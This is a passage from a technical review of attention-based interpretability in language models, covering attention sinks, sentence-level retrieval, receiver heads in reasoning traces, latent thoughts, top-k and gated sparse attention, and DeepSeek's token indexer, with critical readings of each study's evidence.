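This shows that the weight on the sink affects the answers, but not that the links matching the graph cause the improvement. The formula raises all of a token's other weights by the same factor, whether or not they belong to matching links. The method also works when the edges are in arbitrary order, which Liu and colleagues consider important. But the formula contains no information about the graph, so this result is equally consistent with a general benefit from weakening the sink.

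Their comparison of where to apply the change makes a role for the matching heads look less likely. These are the accuracies in percent on two tasks, detecting cycles and deciding whether a graph's nodes split into two groups with edges only between the groups:

| Where the sink's weight is reduced | Llama-3.1-8B, cycles | Llama-3.1-8B, two groups | Qwen3-8B, cycles | Qwen3-8B, two groups |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
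| Nowhere | 66.0 | 23.5 | 39.5 | 17.7 |
| Only in the matching heads | 67.0 | 32.5 | 14.3 | 9.8 |
| In all heads of their layers | 68.0 | 54.7 | 90.5 | 57.0 |
| In all heads of all layers | 67.5 | 0.8 | 81.0 | 63.8 |

Strengthening the matching heads' links in Qwen3-8B made the answers much worse, although it should have helped most if those heads held the useful information. The answers improved only when the other heads in the same layers were changed too. Liu and colleagues suggest that changing single heads disrupts how they work with the rest of the layer. That may be right, but the experiment still gives no direct evidence that the model uses the matching links. A better test would compare raising the weights of only the matching links with raising the weights of only equally heavy links that don't match.

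Some of the gains may have little to do with graphs. Liu and colleagues also asked yes-or-no questions about molecules, which they described as lists of atoms and bonds. On whether a molecule inhibits HIV, Qwen3-8B's accuracy rose from 0.3% to 67.0%. Three other models scored 93.2% both before and after the change, and a fourth scored 6.8%. The two scores add up to 100%, as they would if the three models always answered "no" and the fourth always answered "yes". Either constant answer would score well above 0.3%, so Qwen3-8B probably gave few answers in the required form at first. After the change, it still did worse than a model that always answered "no".

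### Relations between sentences

Attention can also link whole sentences. Abaskohi, Laradji and colleagues (2026), in *SPROUTRAG*, use such links to find the passages of a long document that answer a question. Their system, SproutRAG, runs a model that computes attention between sentences, and combines the maps of all its heads:

$$A_{ij} = \sum_h w_h\, \alpha^{(h)}_{ij}, \qquad M_{ij} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,(A_{ij} + A_{ji})$$

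The head weights $w_h$ are learned and sum to 1. SproutRAG starts with pieces of one or two sentences and repeatedly merges the two pieces or groups with the highest mutual attention $M$, until all the pieces form a single tree. It can then retrieve a single piece or a larger branch, such as all four sentences of a contract clause.

Abaskohi and colleagues multiply recall (the share of relevant passages that a system finds) by precision (the share of its results that are relevant). They compared SproutRAG with other systems and with versions of itself that build the tree differently. These are the scores, with a maximum of 100:

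| Texts | Best other system | SproutRAG, learned head weights | SproutRAG, plain average of heads | SproutRAG, similarity of sentence vectors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Finance, law and medicine (Dragonball) | 31.0 | 39.1 | 30.2 | 32.3 |
| Scientific papers (SCI-DOCS) | 93.0 | 97.7 | 92.1 | 93.2 |
| Legal documents (LegalBench-RAG) | 14.8 | 19.7 | 15.5 | 16.1 |
| Web searches (MS MARCO) | 48.7 | 55.5 | 48.9 | 50.3 |

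SproutRAG beats the best other system by an average of 6.1 points. When it uses a plain average of the attention heads, most of that lead disappears, and its tree is worse than one that uses no attention. Abaskohi and colleagues explain that many heads mainly follow the order of the text, so the average links neighbouring sentences whether or not they belong together.

The learned version does better partly because SproutRAG is trained on pairs of sentences that people have identified as together supporting an answer, with a penalty that pushes up the attention between them. Without that penalty, it scored 32.4 on Dragonball, about the same as the tree based on sentence vectors. The experiment therefore shows that this kind of training can make attention links match a useful relation, and that the match carries over to new collections of text, but not that ordinary training produces such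 links.

The figures also need checking. An appendix gives separate results for one, three and five retrieved passages. On the legal documents, the precision of all nine systems rises by exactly 2.25 points from one passage to three, and by exactly 4.50 points from three to five. Real measurements of nine different systems would almost never show identical increases.

An informal test in *Attention-Weighted Memory Graphs*, a Hugging Face forum thread from August 2026, shows how a choice of heads can fail on new text. One participant measured attention between passages in a small model with 144 heads. In a first trial with nine short passages, attention averaged over all heads mostly reflected how close the passages were in the text, with a rank correlation of 0.92.

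The participant then used 18 texts written from templates to choose six heads, and tested them on 12 others. The heads ranked a related pair of passages above an unrelated pair the same distance apart 94% of the time. But when the unrelated pair shared a name, place or topic, the heads ranked the related pair higher only 12.5% of the time. They were therefore probably responding more to shared vocabulary than to the relation.

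To test 12 natural texts from Wikipedia, the participant chose new heads using a separate set of natural texts. These heads ranked related pairs higher only 48% of the time, which is about chance, and none was among the six that had worked on the templates. Twelve texts are too few to establish how often this happens, but a test on held-out templates alone would have made those six heads look reliable.

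## Attention between the steps of a reasoning trace

Reasoning models write a long chain of steps, called a reasoning trace, before they answer. A trace can run to thousands of tokens and usually contains false starts, repetition and checking as well as the steps that lead to the answer. Researchers use attention to distinguish these kinds of steps, either to shorten traces or to find out which steps an answer depends on.

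### Pooling token weights into links between steps

To link steps instead of tokens, researchers pool a head's attention weights into one number for each pair of steps. Suppose a later step $S$ attends to an earlier step $T$, and $|S|$ and $|T|$ are their lengths in tokens. One can add up the weights over the tokens of $T$ or average them:

$$\text{sum} = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{i \in S}\sum_{j \in T}\alpha_{ij}, \qquad \text{mean} = \frac{\text{sum}}{|T|}$$

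Summing the attention weights of a step's tokens favours long steps. If attention is uniform, a 40-token step gets four times as much as a 10-token step. Taking the mean removes this bias but can favour short steps, because a single token with a high weight raises their mean more. For example, if a 40-token step contains one number with a weight of 0.2, a 5-token step contains one word with a weight of 0.1, and all the other tokens have weights of 0.001, the long step has the larger sum (0.239 against 0.104) but the smaller mean (0.006 against 0.021).

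*ATTNPO* (2026) and *ThoughtFold* (2026), which aim to shorten reasoning, average the attention that a step's tokens receive from the answer. *Attention as a Compass* (2025) instead sums the attention a step receives from all later steps, which also favours early steps because more text follows them.

Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *From Reasoning to Answer*, encountered the length bias in three distilled DeepSeek R1 models, small models trained on the output of the reasoning model R1. They added up the attention weight from answer tokens to the whole trace. Most of the highest-scoring heads were in the middle layers, but one head in the first layer of the Llama version also scored high. Its attention was spread almost evenly across tokens, so the trace's total was large only because the trace was so long.

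### Finding receiver heads

In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) tested attention between sentences against two kinds of intervention. They used a distilled R1 model with 14 billion parameters, and one correct and one incorrect trace for each of ten hard mathematics problems. The 20 traces averaged 144 sentences.

They pooled each head's weights by the mean, then calculated how much attention each sentence receives from sentences at least four places later. Some heads concentrate this attention on a few sentences. To find them, Bogdan and colleagues computed the kurtosis of the scores $x_1, \dots, x_n$ of a trace's sentences:

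$$\text{kurtosis} = \frac{\frac{1}{n}\sum_k (x_k - \bar x)^4}{\Big(\frac{1}{n}\sum_k (x_k - \bar x)^2\Big)^2}$$

If 99 of 100 sentences have the same score and one has a higher score, the kurtosis is 98. If half the sentences have a high score and the other half have a low score, the kurtosis is 1. Bogdan and colleagues use the term "receiver heads" for the heads with the highest kurtosis.

Heads with high kurtosis on one half of the problems tended to have high kurtosis on the other half (a correlation of 0.67). The top 16 heads also tended to attend most to the same sentences, with an average correlation of 0.60. But the correlation between randomly chosen heads was 0.45, so much of this overlap isn't specific to receiver heads.

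Choosing heads by kurtosis ignores the size of the scores. In the example, kurtosis is 98 whether the one sentence leads by 0.1 or by 0.0001, so a head that puts nearly all its weight on a sink at the start of the text can still qualify. The procedure also doesn't remove sinks inside the trace. Wong and colleagues found such sinks thousands of tokens into the reasoning of DeepSeek-14B, and a sentence containing one would look as if all later steps relied on it.

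### Resampling a sentence and blocking it

To measure a sentence's importance without using attention, Bogdan and colleagues had the model write the rest of the trace again, 100 times with the sentence in place and 100 times from just before it. In the second set they kept only the runs in which the replacement sentence $T$ differed in meaning from the original sentence $S$. The importance of $S$ is the difference between the two sets of final answers:

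$$\text{importance}(S) = D_{\text{KL}}\big[\,p(A' \mid T \not\approx S)\ \|\ p(A)\,\big]$$

Here $p(A)$ is the distribution of answers with $S$ in place, $p(A')$ is the distribution without it, and $D_{\text{KL}}$ is 0 if the two distributions are identical.

One problem was to find how many binary digits the hexadecimal number 66666 has. The model was first working toward an answer of 20, because the number has five hexadecimal digits and each represents four bits. The right answer is 19, because the leading 6 is 110 in binary and needs only three bits. The fourteenth sentence of the trace, which suggested converting the number to decimal first, sharply raised the share of correct answers. Forcing the model to answer right after that sentence would not have revealed its importance, because the model had not yet done the calculation.

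By this measure, sentences that state a plan or express doubt matter more than calculations. A calculation often follows from the plan, so the model writes it again if someone removes it. The estimates become unreliable when fewer than about ten replacements differ in meaning.

Receiver heads also attend more to sentences that plan or express doubt than to sentences that calculate. But they attend heavily to sentences that check earlier work, which have fairly low importance when measured by resampling.

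The other intervention leaves the trace unchanged and blocks all later attention to one sentence, in every head and layer. Bogdan and colleagues measured how much this changed the model's predictions in each later sentence. This comes closer to measuring the sentence's direct effect, whereas resampling includes the effects of everything that follows from it. But blocking a whole sentence puts the model in a situation that never occurred in training.

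### What a correlation of 0.22 supports

For every trace, Bogdan and colleagues compared each sentence's receiver-head score with its effect on later sentences (not on the final answer), as measured by resampling. The rank correlation averaged 0.22 across the 20 traces (95% confidence interval 0.17 to 0.30) and was positive in 18 of them.

That is good evidence of a tendency, but a weak basis for picking out which sentences have large effects. A correlation of 0.22 accounts for about 5% of the variation in ranks. If both scores have roughly bell-shaped distributions, the sentence with the higher receiver-head score has the larger effect in about 57% of pairs, compared with 50% by chance. Of the 14 highest-scoring sentences in a trace of 144, two or three would be among the 14 with the largest effects, compared with one or two by chance.

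Noise in the measurements may hide a stronger relation between attention and a sentence's importance. The two interventions, resampling and blocking, had a correlation of only 0.20 with each other, rising to 0.34 for sentences fewer than five places apart. Receiver-head scores had a correlation of 0.19 with the effects of blocking. So attention agrees with each intervention about as well as the interventions agree with each other. This could mean that attention is nearly as good a measure as the interventions, or that nobody has yet measured a sentence's importance precisely. Repeating the resampling and checking how closely the results agree would help to decide between these explanations.

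Position could also produce some of the correlation. Attention is split among more sentences later in the trace, which lowers the scores of later sentences, but these sentences are also closer to the text that follows them, which raises their scores. Bogdan and colleagues acknowledge both effects and report that exploratory checks didn't overturn their findings, but they corrected the 0.22 figure for position only by leaving out close neighbours.

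A correlation of this size justifies using receiver heads as a low-compute way to choose which sentences to test, but a high score alone doesn't establish that a particular sentence mattered.

### Ablating receiver heads

Bogdan and colleagues also ablated receiver heads and compared the damage with that from ablating equally many other heads in the same layers. They used 32 problems and ran the model 16 times on each:

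| Heads ablated | Accuracy without receiver heads | Accuracy without other heads |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 64.1% | 64.1% |
| 256 (13% of all heads) | 48.8% | 52.7% |
| 512 (27%) | 27.7% | 37.3% |

Ablating 128 heads made no significant difference. The gap at 512 heads is significant ($p = 0.02$), but correcting for testing three numbers of heads would raise $p$ to about 0.06. In some late layers, the control also included receivers, because more than half of the heads there counted as receivers and the control used the heads with the lowest kurtosis.

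The experiment gives modest evidence that receiver heads matter more than others. It doesn't show that they matter because they attend to the favoured sentences, since ablating a head removes everything it does.

Evidence is mixed on whether reasoning training produces these heads. In the reasoning-trained Qwen model, the most favoured sentences received 1.8 times as much attention from the top heads as in its base model. A distilled Llama model showed no such difference from its base.

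### From the trace to the answer

Zhang and colleagues studied the last step, from the finished trace to the answer. In the middle-layer heads, attention often moved along the trace as the model wrote its answer, starting at the beginning of the reasoning and ending near words such as "wait" or "alternatively".

One of these heads suggested where a mistake came from. The smallest model had to simplify an expression and dropped the constant −24 after writing "C is 0". As the model wrote this, the head attended to an earlier remark that $0r^3$ is just 0 about five times as strongly as the average over all heads. The model may have confused the two terms. But the head also attended to the correct −24, and Zhang and colleagues didn't test blocking attention to either, so this explanation is plausible but unconfirmed.

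They did use patching on a simpler task, with pairs of questions such as whether 5 or 6 is the number of sides of a pentagon, or of a hexagon. They took the vector for the answer stated at the end of one trace and inserted it into the run for the other question. They measured the effect by

$$\frac{LD - LD_{\text{corrupted}}}{LD_{\text{clean}} - LD_{\text{corrupted}}}$$

where $LD$ is the difference between the scores of the two possible answers after patching. The other two terms are the same difference in the run that supplied the vector (clean) and in the run that received it (corrupted), both before patching. A value of 1 means that the patched run behaves like the clean one. The largest effect in their main example was about 0.5, halfway between the two runs.

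The model therefore relies on that token in the trace. But that token states the conclusion, so the result may show only that the model copies its conclusion into the answer. It doesn't show which earlier steps produced the conclusion. The effect passed from the trace to the answer in roughly the layers where the attention heads had stood out, but patching a whole vector doesn't establish that those heads carried it.

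A model can also attend to reasoning that it no longer needs. *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (Scalena, Candussio and colleagues, 2026) found that models often settle on an answer well before the trace ends, and that the remaining steps don't change that answer's probability. Stopping at that point shortened traces by up to 55% with almost no loss of performance. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) uses shuffled traces to separate attention to content from attention to position. The difference was 7 to 15 percentage points in Qwen3-8B. The paper interprets this to mean that the model reads its reasoning even when that reasoning is "ultimately decorative".

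### Attention to latent thoughts

Some experimental models compute a few internal vectors, called latent thoughts, before answering, instead of writing their intermediate steps in words. Aswal, Ferraz and colleagues (2026) compared how much attention these thoughts receive with what happens when the model has to answer without them, in *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations*.

They trained GPT-2 versions of two such designs, Coconut and CODI. Coconut feeds each thought back in as the next input and replaces written steps with thoughts in stages. CODI learns to compress written reasoning into thoughts. Two controls were a model with learned filler tokens instead of thoughts and a Coconut model with the stages of its training mixed. One task was to follow links in a graph, the other was arithmetic. The attention columns describe the weight on the thoughts from the token just before the answer,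 averaged over all heads and layers:

| Model | Attention, graphs | Accuracy with and without thoughts, graphs | Attention, arithmetic | Accuracy with and without thoughts, arithmetic |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Filler tokens | Considerable | 95.4%, 95.6% | Considerable | 26.4%, 21.4% |
| Coconut | Little | 98.0%, 97.8% | Considerable | 35.7%, 7.7% |
| Coconut, mixed stages | Considerable | 96.0%, 91.8% | Considerable | 30.8%, 39.1% |
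| CODI | Little | 80.0%, 80.0% | Considerable | 41.8%, 25.6% |

In arithmetic, all four models attend to their thoughts, but removing the thoughts lowers Coconut's score by 28 points and raises the score of the version with mixed stages by 8. On graphs, the model with filler tokens attends to those tokens, but its performance doesn't depend on them. Even an ordinary GPT-2, which had not been trained to use latent thoughts, put substantial attention weight on them when Aswal and colleagues inserted them into its input.

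A model that can do without the thoughts can still be influenced by them. On the graph task, Aswal and colleagues took the parts of the thoughts to which the output was most sensitive and amplified them by up to 100 times, which changed some answers. They conclude that influence is a matter of degree. Their models are small, and averaging attention over all heads could hide a single head whose attention does track the effect.

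### Averages over many traces

Useful steps can still receive more attention on average than useless ones. In *Reasoning Denoiser*, Fang, Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues (2026) labelled 4,355 steps that Qwen3-8B wrote on competition mathematics problems, and added up the attention weight each step receives from the last answer token. Informative steps averaged 0.0065, repetitive ones 0.0033 and irrelevant ones 0.0021. Because these scores are sums, part of the difference could come from length if informative steps are longer.

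Fang and colleagues wanted to remove unhelpful steps before a detector judges whether the answer is false. Their method, REDE, uses attention only in training. From many traces it takes the steps with the most and the least attention, learns to separate their vectors, and then filters new traces without looking at attention. These are the results on TruthfulQA for a detector trained on labelled answers, after removing 70% of the steps:

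| Steps removed | AUROC |
| --- | --- |
| None | 0.804 |
| Those with the most attention | 0.572 |
| Those with the least attention | 0.850 |
| The earliest | 0.775 |
| Those chosen by REDE | 0.864 |

Attention clearly contains more information than position does about which steps help the detector. Fang and colleagues argue that attention is useful in aggregate but varies with a trace's length and structure, which is why they don't filter by it directly. REDE's lead over direct filtering supports this only indirectly. The lead is small here, though larger with a detector that needs no labels (0.873 against 0.805). REDE also has access to the content of each step, so unreliable attention may not be the whole reason for the lead. The outcome measured is also the detector's accuracy, which isn't the same as what the model relied on for its answer.

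### Predicting importance from activations

A model's internal vectors, or activations, may be a better guide to important steps than its attention weights. In *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations*, Nikankin, Tutek and colleagues (2026) call a step important if removing it prevents the model from reaching the correct answer. They tried removing steps from traces one at a time, starting with those that had the least influence as measured by gradients. They kept a removal only if the model still got the answer right in at least four of five attempts and might still plausibly write the shortened trace. Between 18% and 31% of the steps remained, depending on the model and the problems.

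They then trained a small classifier, called a probe, to tell important steps from removable ones by their activations. It was right at least 80% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The activations at a step can't contain anything about later steps, so the probe predicts importance before the model has written the text that uses the step. A strong language model that read the trace instead was right at most 60% of the time. The probe's predictions correlated only weakly with a step's length or position, the two main sources of bias in pooled attention.

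These figures somewhat overstate the probe's performance. Nikankin and colleagues left out steps that passed the first selection by gradients but turned out to be removable, and these are probably the hardest to classify. Removing steps in an order set by gradients also worked only a little better than removing them in random order. With OLMo-3 on one of the two sets of problems, random order left a shorter trace (24.1% of the steps, against 26.3% with gradients).

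The probe's 80% and the receiver heads' 0.22 aren't directly comparable. Nikankin and colleagues asked whether the model can do without a step, whereas Bogdan and colleagues asked how the rest of the trace changes when the model writes a different step. A fair comparison would also use pooled attention to score the steps that Nikankin and colleagues labelled. Even if the probe scored higher, the model might not use the information the probe detects to direct its attention.

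## Models that keep only a few attention links

An attention graph leaves out most of a model's links, but the model used all of them to compute its output, because the softmax gives every permitted token some weight. Researchers can also remove small attention weights from the model itself, or train a model to work without most of its links. In both cases, the model computes its output without the missing links.

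### Imposing a top-k rule on a finished model

The simplest approach is to keep only each token's $k$ largest weights in each head and set the others to zero, without retraining. Mudarisov, Burtsev and State (2026), in *Retrieval Capacity of Self-Attention Under Competition*, tested this on nine models with texts of 1,024 tokens, looking for the smallest $k$ that raised prediction loss by no more than 5%. On web text, eight of the models needed between 12 and 85 tokens, and Gemma-7B needed 226. Keeping the same number of randomly chosen tokens did far more damage, so large weights tend to mark the links that matter more.

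A 5% rise in loss is not negligible, though. When the rise was limited to 1%, the eight models measured needed between 51 and 283 tokens. Results on a single task can look better. *Kascade* (2025) reports that Llama-3.1-8B answered one set of questions as accurately with the top 2.5% of tokens as with all of them.

Small weights matter mostly because there are so many of them. Let $M$ be the total weight of the kept tokens, and let $\mu_{\text{kept}}$ and $\mu_{\text{dropped}}$ be the weighted averages of the two groups' value vectors. Dropping the small weights, with or without rescaling the others to sum to 1, changes a head's output by an error of

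$$e_{\text{drop}} = (1-M)\,\mu_{\text{dropped}}, \qquad e_{\text{rescale}} = (1-M)\,(\mu_{\text{dropped}} - \mu_{\text{kept}})$$

If the dropped vectors resemble the kept ones on average, rescaling makes up for almost all of the loss. These are the numbers of tokens needed to stay within the 5% limit:

| Model | Original weights | Rescaled weights |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mistral-7B | 14 | 8 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 33 | 15 |
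| Gemma-7B | 226 | 7 |

Most of Gemma-7B's 226 tokens therefore seem to have kept the sum at its usual size, rather than adding information missing from the top seven.

The required number also grows with the length of the text, so a value of $k$ that keeps the relevant links in a short text may drop them in a long one. Mudarisov and colleagues asked questions about a single fact and added up to 4,000 tokens of background. With no background, Llama-3-8B needed 32 tokens per head to keep its answers about as good as before. With the most background, it needed 316. The chance that any one background token outranked a token of the fact fell from 44% to 17%, but there were about 110 times as many background tokens.

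### The most important tokens may not make the best set

Keeping the top $k$ tokens assumes that the best set consists of the individually best tokens. Mirzanejad (2026), in *When Exact Token Importance Is Not Enough*, shows that this can fail even if one knows exactly how much each token matters. Suppose four tokens have weights of 0.2, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5, and their value vectors are the single numbers 4, −2, 1 and 2.7. The head's output is 2.15. Deleting token 4 or token 1 changes the prediction most, so a ranking keeps those two. After rescaling, they give

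$$\frac{0.2 \times 4 + 0.5 \times 2.7}{0.7} = 3.07$$

Keeping tokens 3 and 4 gives 2.21, which is much closer. Token 1 raises the output and token 2 lowers it, so keeping token 1 without token 2 overshoots.

Mirzanejad then tried every set of four among the 24 most heavily weighted tokens in selected heads of three small models. In 164 of 180 cases, some other set came at least 10% closer to the original prediction than the four tokens with the largest individual effects. The differences were small in absolute terms. Ranking tokens by exact effect changed the model's most likely next token in only four cases, as one might expect when one head changes at a time.

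In one of the models, Mirzanejad also compared ranking tokens by their exact effect with ranking them by attention weight. The exact ranking gave the better set of tokens in 38 of 120 cases, attention weight gave the better set in 48, and the two tied in 34. So attention weights can work as well as exact importance scores for choosing which tokens to keep, even if they measure each token's importance less accurately.

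### Deleting tokens from memory

A top-k rule makes a new selection for every new token, whereas cache eviction permanently deletes stored keys and values to save memory. H2O (2023) keeps the most recent tokens and those that have received the most attention. SnapKV (2024) uses attention within the prompt to choose which tokens to keep for each head.

In the DropKV experiments, keeping 5% of the cache, chosen by attention weight alone, was enough for most long-text tasks, so most tokens with small weights weren't needed for them. But this method sometimes failed badly at finding a planted item. Evicting tokens is risky because a later question may be about a token that has received little attention so far.

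A model that performs well after eviction may still have needed the deleted tokens, since other positions may have copied information from them earlier. A test by Mudarisov and colleagues suggests that such copies are not always enough. They let each token attend only to the first token and the most recent ones. With 2,000 tokens of background, neither Qwen-2.5-7B nor Mistral-7B stayed within the allowed loss, even with 256 tokens. When they chose the tokens by attention weight instead, 32 were enough for Qwen and 256 for Mistral.

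### Training a model to close its links

Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, take a finished model and train it further to work with as few links as possible. They give every link a gate $g_{ij}$ that is either 1 (open) or 0 (closed):

$$y_i = \sum_{j \le i} g_{ij}\,\alpha_{ij}\,v_j, \qquad P(g_{ij} = 1) = \sigma(q_i \cdot k_j)$$

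The function $\sigma$ turns the dot product of the query and key into the probability that the gate opens. A dot product of 4 gives a probability of 98%, and −4 gives 2%. A closed gate removes the token's value vector from the sum, whereas a penalty on ordinary attention weights would only make them small.

Training minimises the expected number of open gates, $N$, on the condition that the prediction loss $CE$ stays at or below a target $\tau$. The two goals are combined as

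$$\max_{\lambda > 0}\ \min_{\theta}\ \big[\,N + \lambda\,(CE - \tau)\,\big]$$

where $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters. While the loss is below the target, $\lambda$ falls and training concentrates on closing gates. When the loss rises above the target, $\lambda$ grows until the model predicts well again. Nobody has to choose a number of links in advance. An additional term keeps the model's predictions close to those of the original.

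| | GPT-2 (124 million parameters) | OLMo-7B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Length of training texts | 64 tokens | 512 tokens |
| Original loss | 3.48 | 2.25 |
| Target loss | 3.50 | 2.29 |
| Links left | 0.22% | 0.44% |

Both models ended within 0.01 of their targets. Draye and colleagues describe this as retaining the original loss, which slightly overstates the result, since a 0.04 rise in loss means about 4% higher perplexity. The sparse OLMo-7B largely kept its scores on standard benchmarks. In a preliminary test with a 1-billion-parameter LLaMA model and a context of 8,192 tokens, the sparse and dense versions were about equally good at finding a planted item (91.9% and 91.8%).

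A 64-token text has 2,080 permitted links per head. If the 0.22% is a share of these links, the average head keeps between four and five for the whole text, and most tokens attend to nothing in most heads. A top-k rule could not produce this, because even $k = 1$ gives every token a link.

Draye and colleagues write that a hard top-$k$ rule breaks a model that has already been trained, but experiments by Mudarisov and colleagues suggest that this depends on $k$. Llama-3-8B stayed within 5% of its original loss when it kept 16 tokens per row, about 3% of the links in a 1,024-token text. After further training, OLMo-7B kept a seventh of that share and lost less than 2%, so such training seems to make much sparser attention possible.

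### Smaller circuits

Closing links was meant to make the model easier to understand. Draye and colleagues used patching to rank heads and links by importance, then counted how many they had to keep to preserve 90% of the model's preference for the right answer. The sparse GPT-2 needed 9 heads to continue a repeated string of letters, while the original needed 61. Across the tasks they plotted for both models, including choosing the right name in a sentence, the sparse versions needed 1.4 to 4.5 times fewer heads and 5.4 to 97 times fewer links.

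The drop in links is partly a result of the method, which leaves few links to count. The drop in heads is more informative, because the penalty does not require the model to concentrate its computation in fewer heads.

The sparse model also makes attribution graphs easier to read. For the prompt "The opposite of 'large' is", five heads carried 80% of the influence of the "large" features on the answer "small", compared with more than forty in the original GPT-2. Averaged over ten graphs, explaining 90% of an edge in the sparse model took 16.1 times fewer pairs of tokens within heads and 3.4 times fewer heads.

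Attention sinks also mostly disappeared. From layer 5 onward, the sparse GPT-2 gave the first token almost no attention. This agrees with the gating experiments by Sun and colleagues, in which heads that could switch off had little need for a sink.

### Does the sparse model explain the original?

If further training only removed links that the original model didn't need, the remaining links would show what the original relied on. Draye and colleagues tested this in GPT-2. They compared each sparse head's open links with the same number of the largest attention weights in the same head of the original. On 300 texts, the overlap was about 5 to 10%, compared with 2 to 5% for randomly paired heads. For the most important heads on two tasks, the overlap was 40 to 50%.

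At least nine in ten surviving links were therefore not among the original head's largest weights. Sinks may explain part of this, because many of the largest weights in GPT-2 go to the first token and the sparse model has dropped most of those links. The published comparison does not mention removing sinks, so the overlap among the other links could be higher.

Draye and colleagues conclude that training reorganised the computation and that the sparse model is not a pruned copy of the original. This weakens their suggestion that much of the original's attention is redundant. A link is redundant in the original if the original can do without it, but the sparse model had 1.2 million training steps in which its computation could change to make up for missing links. Their results do show that a model of the same size can make nearly the same predictions with very few links.

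A sparse model's attention maps describe that model and may not describe the original. The adversarial models trained in 2019 had a similar limitation, because their attention maps described only the adversaries. A sparse model can still suggest hypotheses about the original. Researchers could test one by blocking the links the sparse model kept in the original model, then comparing the loss in performance with the loss from blocking other links of equal weight.

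### Models with built-in selection

Some large models now select a limited number of tokens whenever they process a long text. In its account of DeepSeek-V3.2, the Chinese company DeepSeek (2025) describes a small additional component, the indexer, that scores every earlier token $s$ for the current token $t$:

$$I_{ts} = \sum_h w_{th}\,\text{ReLU}\big(q^{I}_{th} \cdot k^{I}_{s}\big)$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and $w_{th}$ sets how much each of the indexer's own heads counts. The model keeps the 2,048 tokens with the highest scores and computes ordinary attention over those alone. In a text of 128,000 tokens, that is 1.6%. The indexer still scores every token, but this takes much less computation than full attention.

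The indexer selects tokens using its own queries and keys (*AttentionIndex*, 2026), so the selection doesn't depend directly on the main model's attention weights. DeepSeek first trained the indexer to imitate those weights, summed over all heads, while the rest of the model stayed fixed. Then it switched on the selection and trained the whole model on another 944 billion tokens. A token that gets a high weight from only one head could have too low a total to be selected, although this may be rare with 2,048 places.

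DeepSeek found no substantial loss of performance compared with the previous model, which used full attention. The version with selection scored four points higher on one independent test of reasoning over long texts.

According to *HiSparse* (2026), GLM-5.1 uses the same method. The newer DeepSeek-V4 models change the method in ways that affect what a link means (DeepSeek, 2026). They merge the keys and values of several neighbouring tokens into one entry before selecting, so a link leads to a short passage rather than a token. Some layers skip this selection and attend to everything in an even more compressed form. Every token also attends to a window of recent tokens. Each head has a learned number in the denominator of its softmax, so its weights can sum to much less than 1.

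DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, which DeepSeek (2026) released in September 2026, selects 512 entries. It was trained with sparse attention from the start, so it never had a dense version. Some of its layers reuse an earlier layer's selection, and others can select only from candidates that an earlier layer picked. A missing link in one of these layers may therefore reflect what was relevant to an earlier layer.

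### What the selector picks

There is little evidence so far on which tokens such selectors choose. *LongCat Sparse Attention* (2026) examined one layer on a prompt where one line contained the answer and many others were distractors. For the question's tokens, the selector chose the answer line far more often than the other lines, and within that line it favoured the key, the value and the connecting "is:".

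This is a single example from the developers. This kind of question repeats the key, so a selector that merely matched repeated words would probably choose the same line. In this example, the developers also don't block the selected tokens to see whether the answer changes.

Training a model with link selection also changes its attention weights. *A Preliminary Study on the Promises and Challenges of Native Top-k Sparse Attention* (2025) compared a Llama model fine-tuned with a top-k rule with an ordinary version. The top-k version concentrated its weights on fewer tokens in most measurements. Its links, like those of the gated GPT-2, are not a reliable guide to the links in a dense model.

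### What an absent link rules out

When a layer of DeepSeek-V3.2 doesn't select a token for the current position, the token's value vector contributes nothing to any of that layer's heads at that position. Removing the token from the candidates would not change their output, because the same 2,048 tokens would still have the highest scores. Replacing it with a different token might change the output, because the new token could be selected.

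A closed gate in the models of Draye and colleagues is weaker evidence that a token has no effect, because the gate acts after the softmax. Suppose a token has weights of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and only the gate to token 2 is open. The head's output is $0.2\,v_2$. Removing token 1 before the softmax raises the weight of token 2 to 0.67 and more than triples the output. Token 1 has no link, but it still affects the output by competing for weight.

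In either kind of model, the missing token can still influence the answer through other layers and positions. The window of recent tokens alone can in principle carry information back 40 window lengths over 40 layers, although DeepSeek cites earlier work in which the effective distance was much shorter.

The presence of a link doesn't prove reliance either. DeepSeek-V3.2 selects 2,048 tokens even when five would be enough, and it selects every token in a text of 2,048 tokens or fewer. An open link in the sparse GPT-2 is better evidence, because training penalised every open link and kept those that helped predictions on average. Ablation is still needed to tell whether a particular answer depended on the link.

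To show that a token passed no information to the answer, one would have to check that no chain of links connects them through the layers. That check is feasible with four or five links per head, but when every layer selects thousands of tokens, some chain will almost always exist.
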